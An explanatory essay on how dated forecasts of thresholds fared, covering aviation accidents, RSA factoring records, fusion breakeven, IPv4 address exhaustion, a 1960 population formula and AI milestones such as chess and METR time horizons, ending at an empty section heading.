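By the 1990s the rate of fatal accidents per flight had levelled off after falling steeply in the early jet age, while the number of flights kept growing. If traffic grows by 5% a year and the rate stays the same, the number of fatal accidents doubles every 14 years. Aviation safety officials feared that frequent disasters would destroy public confidence in flying even if each flight was as safe as before.

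In 1997 a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The US government, airlines and manufacturers formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to work out how to achieve it. The team studied past accidents, estimated how many each possible remedy would have prevented, and started with the most effective remedies. In many crashes, pilots had flown a working aircraft into the ground, so airlines installed systems that compare an aircraft's position with a terrain map and warn the crew in time. Later the team also looked for early signs of danger in data from ordinary flights.

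By the team's own estimate, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Worldwide, nobody died in a passenger jet crash in 2017, although there was much more traffic than in the 1990s. Serious accidents still happen. In January 2025, 67 people died when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington.

Newer aircraft and better engines would have prevented some crashes without any programme, so the team cannot take credit for the whole improvement. But the warning did change what people did. Hetman observed that people make forecasts to inform later decisions, which can make a forecast self-fulfilling or self-defeating. The crash forecast followed correctly from its assumption of a constant accident rate, but it failed because the people who took it seriously were able to lower that rate.

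## How did dated forecasts fare for factoring, fusion, internet addresses and population?

Forecasters have also dated thresholds in cryptography, fusion research, internet engineering and demography. In the first three fields, they knew where the threshold was, so most of their errors came from misjudging the trend. The most famous population forecast had no real threshold, because its curve became infinite.

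### Factoring was on schedule until 2009

Much of the internet's encryption has relied on RSA, a system in which each public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product, or recover the two primes, can work out the private key and read the messages. Factoring time rises steeply with the length of the product, so the thresholds are the key lengths that people use. Many people used 512-bit keys (155 decimal digits) in the 1990s, and 1,024 bits (309 digits) later became standard. A forecast of when numbers of a given length will be factored also gives a deadline for switching to longer keys.

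Estimates that ignore progress can be far off. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers factored it in 1994.

Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, extended the record itself. The best known method, the number field sieve, should take a time proportional to

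exp(c × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number and c is a constant, about 1.92 for numbers with no special form. The second factor in the exponent changes so slowly that Brent ignored it. The logarithm of the time then grows with the cube root of the number of digits. If computers double in power at regular intervals, the logarithm of what they can do rises in a straight line, so the cube root of the record length should too. Brent fitted that line to records from 20 digits in 1964 to 155 digits in 1999:

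year = 13.24 × (number of digits)^(1/3) + 1928.6

| Digits | Bits | Brent's line | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 576 | mid-2002 | December 2003 |
| 200 | 663 | start of 2006 | May 2005 |
| 232 | 768 | end of 2009 | December 2009 |
| 250 | 829 | start of 2012 | February 2020 |
| 260 | 862 | early 2013 | 3 September 2026 |
| 270 | 896 | early 2014 | 19 September 2026 |
| 309 | 1,024 | early 2018 | not yet, publicly |

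*Two hundred digit number factored* (2005) gives the dates for 174 and 200 digits, and Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) gives those for 250 and 260 digits. Brent's line, drawn ten years earlier, predicted the date of the 768-bit factorization to within weeks. Researchers then took another ten years to factor a number eight digits longer.

Brent had given a reason to expect some slowdown. The line implied six or seven more digits a year, but faster computers alone would add only three to four. The rest came from better algorithms, and Brent thought improvements on that scale "seem unlikely to be repeated". The record grew by 7.5 digits a year up to December 2009 but by only 2.3 a year after that, which is less than Brent expected from faster computers alone.

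Reduced effort seems to account for about six to nine years of the delay. By the running-time formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 40 times as much computing as factoring a 768-bit one. Computers become 40 times as powerful in eight years if their power doubles every 18 months, or in just under eleven if it doubles every two years. A team with the same budget and algorithm as the 2009 team would therefore have factored an 896-bit number between late 2017 and late 2020. Brent's line gave 2014, so slower progress in algorithms and chips explains roughly four to six and a half years of the delay, leaving the other six to nine.

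The amounts of computing used support this. The 768-bit factoring took almost 2,000 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), spread over many machines. The next record, set in 2019, took only about 900 core-years, on newer processors. The RSA company had withdrawn its prizes in 2007, and standards bodies were already telling people to move to 2,048 bits, so an intermediate record had little practical importance.

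The factoring record had fallen behind Brent's line before, for lack of effort. According to *Integer factorization records*, a team in Bonn factored a 158-digit number in January 2002 with about 25 PCs. That was almost two years behind the line, but larger efforts had caught up by 2005.

In September 2026 two people broke the factoring record within 16 days of each other, both using AI coding agents. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number, which Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates as about as hard to break as a 74-bit key in ordinary encryption. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored the 896-bit one. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Two records so close together, after six and a half years without one, suggest that both numbers had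 been within reach for some time. But the agents also reduced the human effort needed, by doing programming that would have taken experts a long time.

Weis said that many organizations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys, which by the formula takes about 30 times as much computing as breaking 896-bit keys. An intelligence agency that had already done it would have no reason to say so, so the public record shows only the latest possible date at which a given length became breakable. Brent's practical advice was more cautious than the trend line. He said 1,024-bit keys should stay secure for at least fifteen years unless someone found a completely new algorithm or built a practical quantum computer. As far as anyone knows, they stayed secure for that long.

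### Fusion stalled just below breakeven

A fusion reactor heats deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei merge into helium and release energy. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions the fuel must reach. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his calculation in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

The fuel must first reach about 50 million degrees. Below that, it radiates away more energy than it gains from the new helium nuclei. Compressing it does not help, because heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density.

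It must also hold its heat. If the fuel has density n and temperature T (measured in units of energy), it contains 3nT of heat per unit volume and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ, where τ is called the confinement time. The helium nuclei supply heat at a rate of n²RE/4, where R measures how readily nuclei react at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. Leaving radiation aside, the two rates are equal when

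nτ = 12T / (RE)

At that point the fuel keeps itself hot, which physicists call ignition. Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ, which researchers use as a single measure of progress. Breakeven is a less demanding threshold, reached when the fusion energy equals the energy delivered to the fuel or, in laser fusion, to the target that contains it. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical power plant needs about 20 times breakeven if it holds the fuel with magnets and about 100 times if it uses lasers.

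The leading magnetic design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the record values below and the value planned for the international reactor ITER.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.02 |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 120 |
| 1991 | JET | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 790 |
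| 2039 (planned) | ITER | 7,400 |

The record rose 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years, about as fast as Moore's law. A tokamak needs roughly 1,000 on this scale to break even. Someone who extended the whole trend in 1995 would have expected breakeven within a year and ITER's level by about 2000. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record since.

A slowdown was already visible in the data. The triple product had doubled every 14 months until 1984 but only every four years after that. Even at the slower pace, it would have reached ITER's level in about 2008, three decades before the current plan.

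Progress stopped because the next step required a much larger machine, and governments took decades to agree on it, pay for it and build it. When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to switch the machine on in 2016. JET, the largest tokamak in Europe, produced record amounts of fusion energy in 2021 and 2023. Those experiments returned about a third of the energy put in, but Wurzel and Hsu point out that they were partly rehearsals for ITER and did not aim at a record gain.

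In 1976, American planners predicted that the date of a demonstration fusion reactor would depend on funding. They expected one in 1990 with the largest budget they considered and in 2005 with a moderate one. They gave no date for the smallest budget because they thought it would never produce a reactor, and by the 1990s actual funding was even lower. Their forecast was more useful than that of the physicist Homi Bhabha, who predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion within two decades.

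Laser fusion reached breakeven first. At the US National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams heat a small metal cylinder, which emits X-rays that crush a fuel capsule inside. The laboratory planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012, based largely on computer simulations, but the real capsules collapsed less evenly than the simulated ones. On 5 December 2022, ten years late, a shot released 1.5 times the energy of the laser pulse. By April 2025 the best shot had released 4.13 times the energy of its pulse.

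The date of ignition depends on the definition. Wurzel and Hsu count a shot on 8 August 2021 as ignition in the physical sense, because the fuel's own heat made the burn spread. The National Academies' definition requires more fusion energy than laser energy, which the facility achieved 16 months later. The facility is still far from breakeven if we count the electricity the lasers draw from the grid, about 300 megajoules a shot.

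Energy yields did not rise smoothly towards ignition either. The August 2021 shot released about eight times as much energy as the best one that spring, because hotter fuel reacts faster and so heats itself further. Beyond ignition, the triple product is no longer a good guide to performance. It fell in the best shots because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner. It has a similar flaw in tokamaks. TFTR holds the record partly because its fuel was extremely hot, beyond the range where more heat helps. In 1997, JET achieved the highest energy gain of any tokamak, but its triple product was not a record.

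### Internet addresses ran out sooner than the 2003 forecasts

IPv4, version 4 of the internet's addressing system, uses 32-bit addresses, so there are about 4.3 billion of them. A central body, IANA, held the unused addresses and gave them to five regional registries in blocks of 16.8 million. The threshold was reached when IANA's pool was empty, and anyone could look up how many blocks were left.

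The first warning about internet addresses proved wrong because engineers acted on it. According to The ISP Column (2008), a 1990 forecast showed that the 16,384 networks of the popular middle size, each with about 65,000 addresses, would run out by 1994. Engineers responded by allowing networks of any size, and later by letting many computers share one public address. In the early 1990s, a working group also estimated that the whole pool of addresses would last until between 2008 and 2011.

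Geoff Huston, a network scientist in Australia, took up the question again in 2003 and kept revising the answer:

| Forecast made | Central pool empty | Regional pools empty |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 2019 | 2022 |
| September 2003 | – | 2037 |
| November 2005 | May 2012 | May 2013 |
| July 2007 | late 2009 or early 2010 | mid-2010 |
| May 2009 | mid-2011 | early 2012 (first region) |
| What happened | 3 February 2011 | April 2011 (first region) |

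*IPv6 adoption at critical phase* (NRO, 2011) reports the outcome for the central pool. That outcome fell within the range the working group gave in the early 1990s, although the group could not have known how much engineers would slow the consumption of addresses or how fast the internet would grow.

The July 2003 forecast, in The ISP Column (2003), assumed that demand would grow in proportion to the size of the network. Two months later Huston assumed constant demand instead. Huston (2005) recalls in *IPv4 Address Lifetime Expectancy Revisited* that this second model had the world using 3.75 blocks a year, half a block of which came from addresses that organizations already held but did not use. The central and regional pools had about 105 blocks left, enough for some 32 years. This change of assumption moved the forecast exhaustion date by 15 years. The choice of formula mattered much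 less in the hindcasts across many technologies, but this forecast extrapolated a few years of data over several decades.

Both 2003 forecasts used data from a slump. *Predicting the End of the World* (Huston, 2009) explains that the internet was still recovering from the dot-com crash, and that address consumption tripled over the next six years to about 12 blocks a year. By November 2005 the data showed some of this growth, and the forecast in *Numerology* (Huston, 2005) was only 15 months too late. CircleID's *When will we run out of IPv4?* reports that the engineer Tony Hain had published a rival estimate of about 2010, which was too early.

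In May 2007 someone at a conference pointed out to Huston that recent growth was faster than the fitted exponential. *The End of the (IPv4) World is Nigher!* (Huston, 2007) reports that a quadratic curve fit better and moved the projected exhaustion date from 2012–2014 to around the end of 2009. An exponential eventually outgrows any quadratic, but the address pool was going to run out long before that, so only the fit to the latest few years mattered. The new date was about a year too early because the financial crisis slowed demand. For a year from mid-2008, the forecast date stayed two years away, much as the carbon budget had "three years left" in two successive editions.

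Huston found that the forecast would not become more certain as the pool shrank. Over the previous three years the registries had made 19,577 allocations, and 221 of them accounted for half the addresses allocated. At that rate, about 140 decisions by large network operators would use up half of the remaining pool, and if those operators all hurried, it could run out more than a year sooner. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *IPv4 Exhaustion* suggested that the forecast could cause such a rush.

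An allocation rule also brought forward the date when IANA ran out of blocks. In 2008 the registries considered having IANA hand out its last five blocks at once, one to each region, and the policy took effect in 2009. IANA had 30 blocks left in May 2009, so only 25 were available for normal use, enough for about two years at 12 a year. On 31 January 2011 the Asia-Pacific registry took two blocks, which triggered the rule, and IANA gave out the last five on 3 February. Huston's forecast, made 21 months earlier, had put the date about four months too late.

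Huston had warned that life on an IPv4-only network would become messy and expensive after that. The internet kept working without a complete switch to IPv6, the planned replacement, which has far more addresses. Providers put more customers behind each shared address and bought unused addresses from one another, as Huston had suggested in 2007 they might. Forecasters eventually dated the threshold quite well, but crossing it mattered less than many of them had feared.

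### A population curve that became infinite in November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in *Science*:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The population formula was fitted to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of only 7%. It gives an infinite population at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, with an uncertainty of five and a half years either way.

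The formula follows from the single assumption that the percentage growth rate rises with population. The team argued that people who can communicate work together, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits. Because the exponent is so close to one, each doubling takes about half the time left before 2026. Stine's speed curve went to infinity in the same way.

| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
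|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, although current estimates put it about level with the curve by then. On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive.

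The growth rate showed much earlier than the total population that the formula had failed. The formula implies yearly growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. The total stayed ahead of the formula for almost another twenty years only because of the lead it had built up, so someone who checked only the total in 1987 would have thought the formula was still working.

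Population growth sped up after the Second World War because medicine and sanitation cut death rates, especially among children, while birth rates stayed high. Birth rates later fell too, because parents who expected their children to survive had fewer, contraception became widely available, and more women went to school and took paid work. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today.

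*1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes a feedback loop that broke. A larger population had produced more technology, and better technology had supported a larger population. Once richer societies started having fewer children, more technology no longer meant more people. The formula did not include births or deaths, so it could not have signalled this change.

The team had tested the formula by working out what earlier rulers could have predicted with it. They claimed that, with the population figures of their day, Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the 2026 date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. But this tests only whether the predicted date converges as data accumulate, and it could converge on the wrong date. Refitting the curve can also postpone the date indefinitely. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that the same type of curve fits reasonably well if the population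 becomes infinite in about 2100 instead.

To forecast a country's population, the United Nations starts with the number of men and women of each age. For each year ahead, it subtracts deaths using the death rate at each age, adds births using the birth rate of women at each age, and adjusts for migration. Everyone who will be over 20 in twenty years is already alive, so most of a forecast that far ahead depends on people demographers can already count. The rest depends mainly on how many children women will have.

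In 1958, two years before the *Science* article, the UN's middle projection for world population in 2000 was 6.3 billion, about 2% too high. The article's formula was 14% too high for the same year. The formula also gives late 2003 as the date when population would reach 8 billion, about 19 years before the UN's date of 15 November 2022.

The UN's forecasts of when the world's population would reach eight billion were off by a few years at most. In the early 1980s it projected 8.2 billion people for 2025, which agrees with the current estimate. In 1999 it expected the eight-billionth person in 2028, in 2011 it said 2025, and in 2019 it said 2023. The 1999 forecast was less accurate than the one from the early 1980s, partly because birth rates in Africa then fell more slowly than the UN had assumed.

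Nobody still knows to within a year when the world's population reached 8 billion. Many countries count their people rarely or badly, and an error of 1% in the world total is about 80 million people, more than a year's growth. The US Census Bureau, which makes its own estimates, put the date at 26 September 2023, ten months after the UN's date.

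## How have dated forecasts of AI milestones fared?

Forecasters of computer chess, like those of factoring, knew exactly where their threshold was. People and programs were rated on the same scale, and the threshold was the world champion's rating. Forecasters of other AI milestones have had much rougher measures.

### Chess programs and the world champion

The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings into the share of the points that the stronger one should win:

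expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A player rated 200 points higher should score 76%. In January 1990 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2,800.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1,400 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,850 (from six games) |

The top chess program's rating rose about 55 points a year between 1967 and 1988. Deep Thought was then 250 points below Kasparov's 1990 rating, or closer to 350 after adjusting for American ratings running higher than international ones. At that rate, a program would have caught up between 1993 and 1995. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997.

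| Forecast | Program beats the champion | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Deep Thought's builders, 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1990 | 1998 | 1 year too late |

Simon and Newell, two founders of AI research, had no computer chess ratings to extrapolate because no program had yet played in a human tournament. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolated the ratings at 45 points a year. Kasparov instead underestimated how fast computers would improve. In 1988 he dismissed the idea that a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat one that November.

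Deep Thought's builders knew the most about the technology but overestimated how much speed would help. They expected a machine a thousand times as fast to be rated about 3,400, a gain of some 80 points for each doubling of speed. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, against Deep Thought's 700,000, and gained only 40 or 50 points for each of those eight doublings.

Even with a good scale, the crossing date is uncertain. Kasparov beat an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, which suggests it was 120 points weaker than he was. The 1997 result suggests the later version was 60 points stronger. But six games measure a player's strength only to within about 100 points either way, or two years of progress. Programs on ordinary computers drew matches with the best players in 2002 and 2003, and one beat reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006.

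Newell and Simon thought that a successful chess machine would capture the core of human thinking. Deep Blue could only play chess, so reaching the milestone had few of the consequences they expected.

### Matching the brain's computing power

General intelligence had no measure comparable to a chess rating, so several forecasters extended the trend in computing power to the level they thought the brain had. We can score their predicted dates for reaching that level separately from their assumption that human-level ability would follow.

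In 1998 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second to match the human brain. He started from the retina, whose job is well understood. A computer needs about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so Moravec multiplied the two numbers. His estimate a decade earlier, in the book *Mind Children*, was 10¹³.

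| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer by 2010 | 2003, for about $5 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2020, in a $500 games console |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | cheap computers in the 2020s | early to mid-2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer by about 2020 | short by a factor of 80 to 300 in 2020 |

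These comparisons favor the forecasters, because graphics chips reach such speeds only on work that can be split into many parallel pieces. Even so, Moravec's hardware dates were right or too late, while Kurzweil's was much too early.

The assumption about ability did worse, because when a university in Virginia assembled the 2003 supercomputer from desktop machines, nobody had a program that would make it behave like a person. Moravec's answer was that software would catch up once many researchers could afford such machines. The rapid progress of neural networks on cheap graphics chips after 2012 somewhat supports his argument.

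Even if the assumption is right, the threshold is very uncertain. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, reviewing the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought that matching the brain would probably take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computing power doubles every two years, crossing that range takes 27 years.

In a 2020 report, also for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, rather than run one. Cotra assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and considered several possible amounts of training. The smallest was one human childhood, about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. The largest, around 10⁴¹, was all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution. Cotra weighted these possibilities, projected how much computing developers could afford each year, and got a median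 date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. Two years later Cotra moved it to 2040.

Some of the report's inputs can now be checked. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and outside estimates for the largest run are around half that. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two or three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated that this halving took eight months for language models, so the report's dates were too late on this count. The childhood figure, which Cotra had given little weight, was too low as a threshold. GPT-4, released in 2023, used roughly 20 times as much computing in training and was far from matching people at most work.

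### METR's time horizon

A forecaster following Moravec or Cotra could see the predicted hardware become available without learning how close AI was to human-level ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures ability directly.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI system then attempts every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve to the results:

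chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)

A system has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon, and β measures how sharply that chance falls for longer tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. The system is usually several times faster than a person.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about 50 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it had doubled every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings would have brought it to just under 7 hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives the actual figure as about a work week, or 40 hours, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in May 2028, just over three years after March 2025. That forecast was at least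 a year and a half too late.

A forecaster who trusted the latest data more would have done better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Starting from the same 50 minutes, a doubling time of 165 days gives September 2027 for 40 hours, and 131 days gives February 2027. Enlarging the task set therefore moved the date half a year earlier, which was the right direction. Neither trusting nor discounting the latest data is always safe, since the chip roadmap committee was right to ignore a recent acceleration in 2003.

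Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, probably explain much of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, and that reasoning models, after a one-off jump, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Something similar happened to top speeds when rockets took over from aircraft.

People who followed the measure closely also misjudged it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) raised the year-end estimate to more than 100 hours. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, when the longest was 2 hours 17 minutes.

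| Forecast | Latest data used | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling | February 2025 | 7 hours |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | autumn 2025 | 40 hours |
| Cotra, January | November 2025 | 24 hours |
| Cotra, March | February 2026 | over 100 hours |
| Reported in November | – | about 40 hours |

The second row uses a scale that combines many tests. A score of C on this scale corresponds to a horizon of e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. The published trend passes 3.35 in November 2026, which gives a horizon of 40 hours. The match is partly luck, since an error of 0.1 in the score would change the answer by about 45%. The same trend gives a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028.

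Forecasts for work without written reasoning fell behind actual progress even faster. A research team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon for such work could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that this model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

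### How exact is 40 hours?

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because too few tasks were hard enough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than a year of progress at recent rates. Of the 31 long tasks in the January set, only five had human times that were measured rather than estimated. METR then added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the new results in November.

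ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them all by 2.3. That error would move the date a threshold is crossed by about four months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and by more than eight months if the doubling time were seven months.

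Multiplying the length of a task by ten also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models covered most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the steady growth since then represents more progress than it appears to on the chart.

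The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. If it is, adding a fixed delay to METR's curve will not give a date for real research work.

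Other tests gave similar results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

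### An S-curve with a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at the inflection point. The best models in the spring and summer of 2025 had horizons between about 1.5 and 2.3 hours, so an inflection point in that period implies a ceiling between about 3 and 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling before the simple version was published, with a horizon of almost five hours when METR measured it in December.

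The paper's more careful version multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. The first inflects in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Their product follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. With a seven-month doubling time, the exponential had reached only 4 or 5 hours by July 2026, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. Growth up to November shows no sign of the plateau either.

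The simple S-curve had by far the smallest errors on the data it was fitted to, with an average squared error less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues had chosen it to minimize that error, which depends mostly on the few longest horizons, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Nagy and colleagues had dropped a formula from their hindcasts because it too fit closely but forecast poorly. According to METR, the S-curve forecasts poorly because its early part looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

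Ge and colleagues said they only wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. Their attempt to date the slowdown from the curve alone failed, but it is still an open question whether growth depends on new breakthroughs like reasoning, as they argued.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to foundation results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

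That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%. The outcome of a bet on when AI would pass 90% would therefore have depended on which set-up the bet named. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model, had already reported a score of 99.9%.

A forecaster could hardly have dated this by extending a trend, because a score near zero shows only that the test is too hard for now and gives no slope to extend. The Rosetta Stone paper describes a related problem with its own method, which probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because nearly all the scores on them are still near the minimum. A forecaster in March would have had to rely on how quickly models had mastered earlier tests.

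### Forecasters have moved their own dates

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but we can see how stable they are. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published its dates repeatedly:

| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman AI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| around the start of 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
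| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 (all authors) |

The first row comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and the next two come from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, because a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. The November forecast therefore puts a harder milestone before the date Kokotajlo had given in April for an easier one.

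The group originally set its threshold as a time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two "huge weaknesses" of this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. First, it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people disagree strongly about whether the horizon's growth will keep accelerating. In August the group switched to measuring how much AI speeds up programmers.

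Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November.

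They then estimated a new date in several ways. A linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave the summer or early autumn of 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Several of these methods rely on the same estimate or on what companies say about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

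Larger groups have also changed their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, down from 2164. The dates for these two similar-sounding milestones are 69 years apart, and changing the wording of a question can move an answer by 10 to 15 years. Forecasts on forecasting sites have moved even further, but the field has almost no resolved forecasts by which to judge any of these predictions.

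### OpenAI's dated research goals

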